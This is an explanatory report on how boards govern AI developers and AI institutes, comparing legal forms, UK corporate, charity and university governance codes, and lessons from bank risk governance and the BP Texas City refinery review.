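# Board governance of AI research organisations and AI institutions

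## What a board does and the legal forms AI organisations take

Board governance is the set of rules and practices through which a small group, the board, directs an organisation that others run from day to day. The law holds the board responsible for the organisation. Board members are called directors in companies and trustees in British charities. The chief executive and the staff make up management, which reports to the board. Most board members have careers elsewhere and give the role a few days a month at most.

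Organisations that research or build artificial intelligence (AI) adopted board governance from older companies and charities, and they use several versions of it. Who can hold a board to account, and for what, depends first on the organisation's legal form.

### The board's four jobs

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that state law puts a company's affairs under its board, which may manage them itself or direct others who do. In practice, boards direct others. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the usual arrangement, in which the board picks and oversees the chief executive and the other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. The board acts by vote and gives its instructions through the chief executive, so a single director cannot order a research team to stop an experiment.

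The OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists nine functions for a board in its international principles of corporate governance, and most of them fall under four jobs. The board sets strategy by approving the long-term plan and the budget and deciding how much risk of each kind the organisation may take (its "risk appetite"). It oversees management by checking results against the plan and making sure that systems exist to catch false accounts, lawbreaking and other dangers. It makes the major decisions that it has not delegated, such as acquisitions and large capital spending. It also hires the chief executive, judges that person's work and dismisses them if necessary.

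Major decisions at an AI company can involve very large sums. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OECD's list of board responsibilities covers spending of that kind but not the release of a new AI model, so each developer has to settle whether the board or management decides on releases. The board's other three jobs depend on its power to dismiss the chief executive, because a board has few staff of its own and cannot carry out a strategy that the chief executive resists. It has to persuade that person or replace them.

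### Care and loyalty

One of directors' two main duties is the duty of care, which requires them to do the job attentively and learn enough before deciding. Delaware directors need to read only what is material to the decision, but they must examine management's information critically. A court reviewing their conduct will ask how long they had to decide, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice.

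The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own, which rules out self-dealing. In Delaware, it also forbids them from having the company break the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to ensure that compliance policies exist and that senior managers follow them.

Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under Delaware's "business judgment rule", judges do not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out to be unwise. Directors normally breach the duty only through gross negligence, and a company's charter may free them from paying damages even for that, though not for disloyalty. A board that studied a harmful model seriously before approving it would therefore have a strong defence if stockholders sued, much stronger than if it had never asked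 for the test results.

In an ordinary company, directors owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, owe them to the same parties but must weigh more interests when making decisions. The directors of a nonprofit and the trustees of a charity owe their duties to the organisation and its purposes. A unit with no board has no directors, and its staff owe only an employee's duties to their employer.

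Directors owe the same duties, including loyalty, whether an investor or a safety-minded trust elected them. The OECD warns boards against acting as an assembly of representatives, and holds that even a subsidiary's directors owe loyalty to that company and all its shareholders, rather than to the parent.

### Five legal forms

Each of the five forms has a current AI example. Meta Platforms, which develops AI models alongside its social networks, is an ordinary listed company. Anthropic is a PBC whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company has not listed its shares. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

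The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015, and in July 2026 it was advertising for a new chair. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

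| Form | Example | Who appoints the board | What the board must pursue | Who can enforce that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Meta | Stockholders | The best interests of the company and its stockholders | Stockholders, by vote or lawsuit |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic | Stockholders; at Anthropic, a trust holding a special share elects four of the seven directors | A balance of stockholders' financial interests, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects | Stockholders, if they own enough shares to sue |
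| Nonprofit that controls a company | OpenAI Foundation | Sitting directors usually choose new ones; the nonprofit appoints the company's board | The nonprofit's mission | State attorneys general for the nonprofit; the nonprofit for the company |
| Charity or university-backed institute | Alan Turing Institute | Whoever the governing document names | The charity's purposes, for public benefit | The charity regulator and the courts |
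| Unit with no board | CAISI | Nobody; the parent body chooses the unit's head | The tasks that the law or the parent body sets | The parent body's leaders; for a public unit, also the legislature |

Anthropic observed in 2023 that only stockholders in an ordinary company can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors are often paid in shares, so every mechanism pushes the board towards financial returns. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, but the State of Delaware similarly says that loyal directors look for the legal and ethical course that is best for stockholders.

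Individual stockholders may still have little say. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise the matter at annual meetings. SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk. When one person controls most of the votes, that person effectively chooses the directors.

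Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to. A PBC's board must weigh more interests than an ordinary corporation's board, but the form doesn't expand the group that can hold directors to account. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue them for balancing those interests badly.

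Only stockholders can bring that claim, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's offer price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $22 billion. Listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, which allows far smaller investors to bring this kind of suit.

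Those investors would still find it hard to win, because a PBC director's balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board must also give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its purpose. But the board chooses the objectives and measures, and it need not publish the statement unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

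The first court ruling on PBC directors' duties came only on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed capital and sold convertible debt to existing investors, whose ownership would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% on conversion. Other stockholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors pursue the three-way balance instead, and it dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not adequately challenged an informed and disinterested decision. The plaintiffs' main complaint was financial, that the directors had not properly tested the market for a better deal, so the case did not settle how a court would treat a board that neglected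 its public purpose.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form mainly permits a board to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates its value with Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, whatever they thought of the buyer. A PBC board could have weighed other factors. The form doesn't force a board to use that freedom, however, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

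OpenAI's structure adds a nonprofit above the PBC. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they owe duties both to a charitable mission and to a company with outside investors. Delaware's attorney general addressed part of this conflict when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This rule is stricter than the PBC statute, which requires directors to balance those interests against others.

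A charity has no stockholders. Its trustees' main duty is to advance its purposes, as NCVO's *The legal duties of trustees* explains. They share responsibility equally, according to the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee*. The Commission, which regulates charities, warns in its *Charity trustee* guidance that trustees who spend the charity's money on the wrong purposes may have to repay it themselves.

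The regulator can also open an inquiry without waiting for a lawsuit. Staff at the Alan Turing Institute complained to the Commission in 2025 about the institute's governance and internal culture, and the Commission opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The institute told applicants for two trustee posts that it had since appointed a new chief executive, George Williamson, and cut a portfolio of more than 100 projects to a focused programme.

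CAISI's leaders answer to officials in the agency and the department above them, who can change the unit's tasks or its management. An AI laboratory inside a larger company is in a similar position, because the parent's executives direct it and the parent's board has many other businesses to watch. If such a unit finds something alarming, no separate group has a legal duty to the unit to hear it and act.

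### Safety frameworks

Many AI developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on how they assess and respond to severe risks. A typical framework names the dangers to test for, such as help with building biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and commits the developer to particular safeguards once a model crosses it. Such a framework appeals to boards because they can settle the rules before anyone is under pressure to launch.

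A board can retain the power to impose stricter safeguards than a framework requires. Transformer reported that, under the Delaware attorney general's terms, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can demand further safeguards or halt a release even where the risk thresholds that bind management would allow it.

### Why technical AI work strains a part-time board

Much of the evidence that an AI company's board reviews is hard to interpret. Financial accounts follow published standards and an outside auditor has checked them, but reports on a model's dangerous capabilities have no equally settled format. If a report shows that a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, directors need to know whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts, and whether a little more training would change the result.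 A low score can result from a weak model or a weak test, and a director with a background in banking or diplomacy will struggle to tell which. The duty of care still requires critical review, so such a director has to rely on someone else's expertise.

A board that meets once a quarter also works from old information. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, roughly the time between two such meetings. Developers also retrain models and connect them to new tools, so a safety result in the last board pack may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, said in the Foundation's announcement that rapid progress had made the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever". Board members have limited time to keep up with these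 changes. The Alan Turing Institute asks its chair for about 30 days a year, roughly one working day in eight, and does not pay its other trustees.

The people who build a model often also test it and report the results, and they work for the chief executive whose judgement the board is supposed to check. Even if nobody lies, a team that has spent months preparing a launch will tend to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and management decides which results reach the board. The OECD's remedies include internal auditors with direct access to the board and a confidential channel for staff concerns, but an auditor who knows accounts may not know how to test a model. Outside bodies also depend on management for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it has a broad right to request information from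 the company, but that the company may withhold material to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees also need to know what to ask for if the right is to help them.

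## Which corporate, charity and university governance rules fit AI organisations

A governance code is a published set of rules on how a board should organise itself. The law requires directors to be careful and loyal, but it leaves open how many of them should be independent of management, which committees they need and what they should report each year. Companies, charities and universities each have their own codes that cover these matters, and an AI organisation can adopt one even where it has no obligation to.

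### Comply or explain

Most codes work by "comply or explain", which means an organisation either follows a provision or says publicly why it does not. Many are modelled on the British code, which descends from one that the Cadbury Committee wrote in 1992. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the current edition, the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which combines broad principles with 41 narrower provisions. Listing rules require a company to report how it applied the principles and to explain any departure from the provisions. For example, a company may keep its chair beyond the nine-year limit in Provision 19 if it explains why.

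According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), a good explanation for departing from a provision gives the background, a convincing reason, the risks of the alternative and a date for returning to compliance, all in plain language. The FRC regards such an explanation as better evidence of good governance than box-ticking. But its reviewers found several companies that claimed full compliance while departing from a provision without saying so. Companies that depart from Provision 9, on the independence of the chair, often say little more than that the chair is doing well.

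Comply or explain relies on investors to challenge weak explanations, which is a problem when it is applied to AI developers. Suppose a developer adopted a rule on safety testing before release, then departed from it and explained that a competitor was about to launch. Its stockholders might be satisfied with that explanation, and the people exposed to the risk would have no vote. At OpenAI, the most powerful reader of the explanation would be the Foundation, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be reviewing their own explanation. Comply or explain can only work at an AI organisation if somebody outside the board reads the explanation and can act on it.

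### The current codes and whom they bind

The 2024 UK Code applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Provision 29, which asks the board to declare whether the company's most important controls work, took effect a year later, so the first declarations will appear in 2027. The Code binds companies in two UK listing categories, wherever they are incorporated. It does not bind private companies, although the FRC notes that large ones must disclose their governance arrangements and can use a separate set of rules, the Wates Principles, to do so. The Code does not bind Anthropic, which trades on Nasdaq, or OpenAI, which has no listing.

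British charities received a new voluntary code, with no start date, on 3 November 2025, according to Civil Society's *‘Significantly refreshed’ Charity Governance Code published* (2025). Charity Governance Code's *Good governance helps charities achieve their goals* recommends that charities "apply or explain", a gentler version of "comply or explain", and a short statement in the annual report is enough. The Good Governance Steering Group's *Charity Governance Code* (2025) suggests a board of five to 12 trustees, a written list of the decisions that only the board can make, and clear thresholds for bringing other matters to it. The code mentions AI once, where it suggests that charities have a policy on using AI tools.

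In June 2026 the Committee of University Chairs (CUC) replaced the university governors' code with the *Code of Higher Education Governance 2026* (2026), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has a separate code. A university that claims compliance has to meet every "must" provision, but it may depart from a "should" provision if it publishes a compelling reason. The code gives no start date. The CUC published its *Guidance on ‘Apply or Explain’ Reporting* (2026) in August. The code is a natural starting point for a national AI institute, which has similar work and partners to a university.

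Unlike the other three codes, the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance are meant to help policy makers and regulators evaluate and improve their own countries' rules. The OECD last revised them on 8 June 2023, and the G20 endorsed them that September. An AI board can use the OECD's list of board functions as a checklist, but it has to take detailed provisions from the other codes.

### Five assumptions behind the codes

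The codes suit organisations like those they were written for. Five of their assumptions matter for AI, and how well each holds varies between a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models), a research charity with 25 staff and a national institute.

| Assumption | Frontier developer | 25-person research charity | National institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's yardstick is clear | Fails for a public benefit corporation; roughly holds for an ordinary company | Holds in law, though progress is hard to measure | Holds in part; funders and founders may want different things |
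| The hazards are known | Fails | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Outside auditors have settled standards | Holds for accounts, fails for model safety | Holds for accounts, fails for any model testing it does | Holds for accounts, fails for AI safety research |
| Conditions change slowly between meetings | Fails | Usually holds | Usually holds |
| Every member can see every paper | Fails for the most dangerous material | Usually holds | Fails for classified work |

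Under the UK Code, a board exists to promote the company's long-term sustainable success, which means generating value for shareholders and contributing to wider society. An ordinary listed AI developer could use that wording unchanged. A public benefit corporation (PBC), however, has three interests to balance and no set rule for weighing them against each other. At OpenAI, the standard also depends on the issue, because directors do not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security matters.

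A charity has written purposes, but the charity code also calls for measurable impact over time. Trustees of a charity that studies catastrophic risk can count the papers it publishes, but they can't measure how many catastrophes it has prevented. The university code makes obligations to students central to all governance. An institute with few or no students has to decide who takes their place, and its government funder and founding universities may disagree about who that should be.

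The UK Code defines a company's principal risks to include those that could threaten its business model, future performance, solvency, liquidity or reputation. Under that definition, a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen is a principal risk mainly because of the resulting harm to the company. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) is slightly broader, advising boards to also consider how a failure would affect other stakeholders when deciding which controls matter most. It also has a category of "emerging risks", whose probability and impact are hard to assess. Much of a frontier developer's safety agenda would permanently belong in that category, since training can produce abilities that nobody planned.

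The charity mostly faces familiar risks, such as losing a grant or a key researcher, though it occasionally produces a finding that would be dangerous to publish. An institute also faces risks from foreign partnerships. The university code is the most useful of the three for these risks, because it calls for robust board assurance on research risk, geopolitical risk and ethics.

**Outside auditors.** Auditors have settled standards for the accounts of all three organisations but not for model safety, and the UK Code does not provide any. The FRC neither requires nor expects companies to buy outside assurance on their material controls, and Provision 29 does not change the external auditor's scope of work.

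The university code has a better rule, under which the board must be clear about how it obtains assurance. It should define its sources, understand their limitations and satisfy itself that they are independent enough for the level of risk. An AI developer could adopt this rule unchanged. Its board might then have to record, for example, that all its evidence on a model's hacking ability came from the team that built the model.

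**Slow change.** The UK Code calls for a review of controls at least annually, and the charity code suggests financial reports at least quarterly. A developer can release several models between two annual reviews. All three codes allow for unexpected events. The FRC's guidance recommends agreed triggers for taking a serious issue to the board quickly, the university code requires boards to re-examine their assurance after a material change in risk, and the charity code suggests procedures for decisions between meetings. An ordinary organisation uses these measures to supplement its scheduled meetings and reviews, but a frontier developer would need to base its safety oversight on them. The charity and the institute can usually manage with regular meetings, unless a major funder withdraws or a researcher finds something urgent.

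**Shared papers.** Boards decide collectively, so under the codes all members should have the same information. The CUC allows a chair to exclude members from a discussion because of a material conflict of interest if no other approach is practical. It has no comparable rule for a paper that would help someone build a weapon, or for classified material that only some members may read. Yet a director who votes on a summary is as responsible for the decision as one who read the full results. A small charity will seldom face this problem, except perhaps when it tests a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement.

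### The independent majority

The UK Code and the university code set nearly the same minimum number of independent board members. Provision 11 of the UK Code calls for at least half the board, excluding the chair, to be independent non-executive directors (directors who are not also managers). Provision 9 calls for a chair who was independent on appointment. The university code requires an independent chair and an independent majority of the whole board. For a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, both codes set a minimum of four independent members, including the chair.

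They differ on who qualifies. In the university code, independent members are simply those who are not staff or students. Translated to a developer, that test would admit a partner at its largest investor or an executive at its main chip supplier. Provision 10 of the UK Code would count against both. It lists circumstances likely to impair independence, including:

- employment by the company in the past five years
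- a material business relationship in the past three years
- share options or performance-related pay from the company
- close family ties to its directors, senior employees or advisers
- significant links with other directors through other organisations
- representing a significant shareholder
- more than nine years on the board.

Under that list, OpenAI Foundation directors who sit on the company's board would probably count as representing a significant shareholder, and they are also linked to each other through the Foundation. Oddly, the people placed there to protect the mission would be presumed not to be independent. The company's board could still classify them as independent if it clearly explained why, and it could reasonably say that the shareholder they represent is a charity with a public mission. Anthropic's trust raises a similar question, because it elects directors through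 a special share rather than a large financial stake.

Provision 10 also omits some ties that matter in AI, such as a director's personal shareholding in a competitor, or in a supplier whose value depends on the developer's spending. The list is open-ended, so a board can add them. The five-year bar on former employees can also exclude people with relevant expertise, because many of those who know how developers test models have recently worked for one.

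A developer can therefore adopt the number as written but needs to change the definition. It should add financial interests in rivals, suppliers and large customers, and say in advance how it will classify directors who come from a controlling nonprofit or trust.

The charity code has no independent-majority rule, and a small research charity hardly needs one, because its trustees are usually unpaid outsiders. A trustee who works for the main funder is a more likely problem, which the charity's conflicts policy should address. The choice of independence test matters more for a national institute. The head of a founding university would pass the university code's test, but might well fail the test in Provision 10 of the corporate code if that university received money from the institute.

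### The audit committee

Under Provision 24 of the UK Code, an audit committee has at least three independent non-executive directors, or two in a smaller company, and excludes the chair of the board. At least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience. The committee reviews the accounts and oversees internal audit. It also reviews the company's risk management and controls unless the whole board or a separate risk committee does so.

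A developer can adopt all of this as written for its accounts, and one with commitments on the scale of Anthropic's $895.4 billion would be reckless not to. The last task is more difficult, because by default three people chosen largely for their ability to read financial statements would oversee the risks of a new model. The committee as a whole should have competence relevant to the company's sector, which ought to include AI at an AI company, but the rules guarantee a seat only for financial expertise.

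The university code suggests a remedy by requiring boards to be able to scrutinise academic matters without relying on a single independent member. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would need at least two independent directors who can question a safety evaluation, so that one can disagree with the other and the board does not lose its only expert when somebody resigns. The internal audit team would need comparable skills, because rerunning part of a safety test goes beyond ordinary audit work such as checking that the report has the right signatures.

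Board size then becomes a constraint. A seven-member board that only just meets Provision 11 has three independent directors apart from the chair, and all three would have to sit on the audit committee. The remuneration committee, which sets executives' pay, also needs three independent members, although the chair may be one of them. A separate safety committee would draw on the same few people. A developer that wants one should enlarge the board or appoint more independent directors than the Code requires.

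The UK Code's audit committee would need too many of the 25-person charity's board members. Its three members would be a quarter of a 12-person board and more than half of a five-person one. The charity code mentions an audit committee only for large charities, and only "where applicable". Two trustees and a co-opted outsider with technical knowledge would be a workable substitute, and the charity code suggests considering co-opted experts. The university code makes an audit committee compulsory. A national institute can follow that code as written for financial oversight, adding technical members if the committee also oversees research risks.

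### The control declaration

Provision 29 is the newest of the three rules and looks the most promising for AI safety. The board monitors the company's controls through the year and reviews them at least annually. In the annual report, it describes that review, declares whether the "material" controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describes any that were not and what it is doing about them. Each board decides which controls are material. Most companies appear to have identified between 30 and 50, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*. The provision calls for considerably more than companies used to report. When the FRC reviewed 100 of them in 2023, only 27 covered all their material controls.

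An AI developer's list of controls might include restrictions on who can copy its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), dangerous-capability tests before a release, filters that block requests for help with weapons, and the safety team's power to delay a launch. The board could find out fairly easily whether each control existed and whether staff followed it.

Effectiveness is harder to establish for a capability test than for a payment control. To check a rule that two people must approve large payments, an auditor samples payments and looks for the second approval. But staff can run a capability test exactly as designed and still miss what the model can do, and their records will look the same either way. The FRC expects boards to consider a control's design as well as its operation, so a record that staff ran the test would not be enough. The FRC also allows a board that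 cannot determine whether a material control is effective to say so and explain why. For some of a frontier developer's controls, that would be more honest and useful than declaring them effective.

The timing is a worse fit, because the declaration describes the controls on only one day of the year. The FRC does not expect a company to report a failure that it fixed before that day, unless the problem had already become public. A company also need not revise its declaration if something comes to light later. Suppose outsiders copied a developer's weights in March and it repaired the weakness in May. If the theft stayed secret, the board could declare in its annual report that its controls were effective on 31 December. Repairing a payments system prevents further losses, and the company may recover some of the money, but a developer cannot recall a stolen model after fixing its security.

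The published statement may also reveal very little. The FRC does not expect companies to list their material controls or describe how they tested them, and it thinks two pages will usually be enough. Someone reading a declaration that reports no problems might not learn whether it covered model security.

Provision 29 as written fails as a safeguard against dangerous models. A developer could adapt its basic idea, that directors sign a judgement about specific controls. The board would make a declaration before each major release as well as at year-end. It would name the controls, report serious failures even if staff had since fixed them, and have people outside management test the most important controls. The board could send details that would help an attacker to a body with power over it, such as Anthropic's trust, and publish a shorter version.

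Even as it stands, Provision 29 goes further than the main American requirement, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes listed companies report on their financial controls. The FRC notes that Provision 29 covers other controls too. A developer listed only in the United States can comply with the Act without its board declaring anything about the controls on its models.

The smaller organisations need much less. A 25-person charity could list five or six controls on one page, covering its money, its data and any hazardous findings, and have the trustees review them once a year. A national institute could give its main funder a fuller annual statement. The year-end date is less of a problem for an institute that does not release powerful models of its own.

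### Advice for companies that use AI

Most of the guidance on boards and AI from 2025 and 2026 is for companies that buy AI or use it in their work. A typical example is a memorandum from the law firm Latham & Watkins, by Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper, in *Recent Developments for Directors*. It reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a particular committee, and that nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies have identified AI as a material risk. These companies commonly cite risks such as security weaknesses, intellectual property disputes, reputational damage, and biased or inaccurate output. The FRC's guidance similarly prompts directors to ask whether their company or its suppliers are using emerging technologies.

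Some of this advice also applies to AI developers. They too need to decide which committee is responsible for AI, recruit directors who understand it and train the others. Thompson and colleagues add that American securities regulators expect disclosures about AI to be specific, verifiable and free of hype. This matters even more for a company whose share price depends on what its models can do. Developers also use AI in their own offices, so the ordinary advice on accuracy and data protection applies to them directly.

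Guidance for organisations that use AI offers little help with the decisions that only a developer makes. A bank that distrusts a chatbot can switch it off or change supplier, and most of the harm it has to consider falls on itself and its customers. A developer's board has to consider whether to train a more capable model, how to protect the weights from theft and whether to release the model to the public. Boards in banking and high-hazard industries are a closer match, because they have long overseen dangers to outsiders.

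## What banks and high-hazard industries require of their boards

A bank's collapse can lose money for depositors as well as shareholders, and a refinery explosion can hurt people who live nearby. Regulators in both industries therefore expect more of boards than ordinary governance codes require. An AI board can copy several of their rules with few changes. Other rules rely on a record of past losses, a licensing regulator or an engineering standard that AI developers lack.

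### Banks: risk limits and an officer to watch them

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, revised its guidance for boards in July 2015. *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) made risk a larger part of the board's work, and the principles are now a chapter of the committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). National authorities decide how to apply them. Under the principles, depositors' interests come before shareholders', particularly at retail banks, whereas public benefit corporations have no such clear ranking.

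A bank's board starts from a written statement of risk appetite, which the chief risk officer turns into limits for different parts of the business. The bank also decides beforehand what happens when someone breaks a limit, including who tells the board and whether anyone faces discipline.

A board risk committee monitors a bank's risk limits. Systemically important banks must have one, separate from the audit committee. Most of its members are independent, and some have experience managing risk. Its chair cannot also chair the board or another committee. An AI developer with a similar committee could assign model risks to it instead of leaving them to the audit committee, which is the default under the UK Code.

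A bank's chief risk officer leads staff who assess risks independently of the people earning the revenue. The officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet them without executives present. The board or the committee approves the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should announce the removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

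An AI developer could give its head of safety the same protection. It has no banking supervisor, so it would have to choose someone else to hear the reasons, such as the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also notes that some banks let the chief risk officer veto a loan but not approve one, because an officer who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticise it later. A head of safety who signs off a model would have the same difficulty criticising it.

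These arrangements can fail even under supervision. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and risk limits when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had spent months without a chief risk officer. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the assumptions, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. Supervisors had spotted some of the weaknesses but did too little about them. An AI board should be wary if management proposes to redefine a danger threshold shortly after a model crosses it.

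A bank sets its risk appetite within its "risk capacity", which depends partly on its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. This part of the method works poorly for an AI developer, whose capital could pay fines and damages but could not undo the deaths from a weapon that a model had helped someone build. The developer's board can still set limits, for example on how much help a released model may give with pathogens, but it has to justify them by the harm to outsiders because it cannot calculate them from the developer's capital.

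### Named managers

When a committee shares responsibility, there can be no individual to blame. The UK has tried to prevent this in banking since 2016 through the Senior Managers Regime, which makes individuals answerable for specified parts of a bank's work. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) sets out the current version. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how they fit together. Two people who share a role are each accountable for all of it.

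The regime covers the chief executive, the chief risk officer and other top executives. It also covers the chair of the board, the senior independent director and the chairs of the main committees, including the risk committee. It does not cover other non-executive directors.

To discipline a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility", the regulator has to prove four things:

- the person was a senior manager
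- the bank broke a relevant requirement
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

The regulator judges those steps by the circumstances at the time, and a bad outcome alone is not misconduct. Questioning management's figures, following up problems and getting expert advice can all count in a manager's favour.

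No regulator had brought a case under this duty by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. Regulators have used separate conduct rules against individuals. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* describes a man who at various times did some or all of the work of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer, a combination that the Basel principles discourage.

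The threat of punishment may still have changed behaviour. The Prudential Regulation Authority states in *CP18/25* that the regime is widely seen as having made firms safer, though the regulator is assessing its own rules. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reported research that found a greater sense of responsibility among senior managers, and continuing debate about enforcement and culture. Neither source shows that banks with named managers have fewer failures.

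Regulators proposed lightening the regime on 22 October 2026. The regulator now has to approve a new risk committee chair in advance, but under the proposals the bank would check the person itself and notify the regulator. Chief executives, chief risk officers and board chairs would still need approval, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The duty of responsibility would continue to cover everyone in these roles. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027.

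An AI developer could draw up a responsibilities map without waiting for a law. The map might make one executive responsible for the security of model weights, another for dangerous-capability tests and a third for incident reports, and name a director to chair the committee overseeing all three. The board would have to set the penalties itself, and could follow the approach used in banking. The Basel principles call for banks to make major risk-takers' pay reflect results over several years, often by deferring a large part of it, and to recover money from people who broke the rules.

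### The Baker Panel on BP

On 23 March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP's board to commission an independent review. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the 11-member review panel, which included chemical engineers, a union safety specialist and Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety.

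The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined how BP's managers and directors oversaw safety at all five of the company's American refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or repeat the search for the accident's root causes.

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns events such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy, which can kill many people in one accident, by preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failure.

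BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. It took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, but personal and process accidents have different causes. Better footwear and careful driving reduce injuries but don't slow pipe corrosion. Major accidents are also rare, so a refinery can report better injury figures for years while its equipment gets worse. The panel found that relying on injury rates, combined with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence". BP did collect some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident.

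The Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee of BP's board received annual reports from management for 1999 to 2005 that covered the condition of plants and other process safety matters. But the directors relied on what management gave them, and managers combined the figures as they passed them up, so the figures that reached the head of the refining and marketing business no longer showed how individual refineries were performing. The auditors concentrated on whether legally required systems existed, and BP apparently did not use the audits to check whether those systems produced safe results. Some problems, such as overdue equipment inspections, appeared in one audit after another.

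The panel recommended that managers and the board follow both "leading" indicators, such as overdue inspections, which track whether safeguards work, and "lagging" indicators, which count failures such as leaks. The panel also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years, receive annual reports from the monitor and publish BP's progress. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board went further and called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

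A panel that inspects a company after a disaster will usually find faults, and this one did not compare BP with refiners that had avoided a disaster. It noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way. Its main finding holds despite these limits, because it concerns what an injury rate can measure, whatever caused the Texas City accident. It is less clear how much the panel's recommendations achieved. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers. The panel had been asked to review only refineries, and BP had not applied the lessons widely enough in its other businesses.

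### Guidance for directors of dangerous plants

In the official guidance that followed, the OECD's *Corporate governance for process safety* (2012) encouraged every director and chief executive of a major-hazard company to answer questions testing their own awareness and knowledge. A bank board can satisfy the Basel principles with a good mix of skills across its members, but the OECD wants every director to know something about the hazard.

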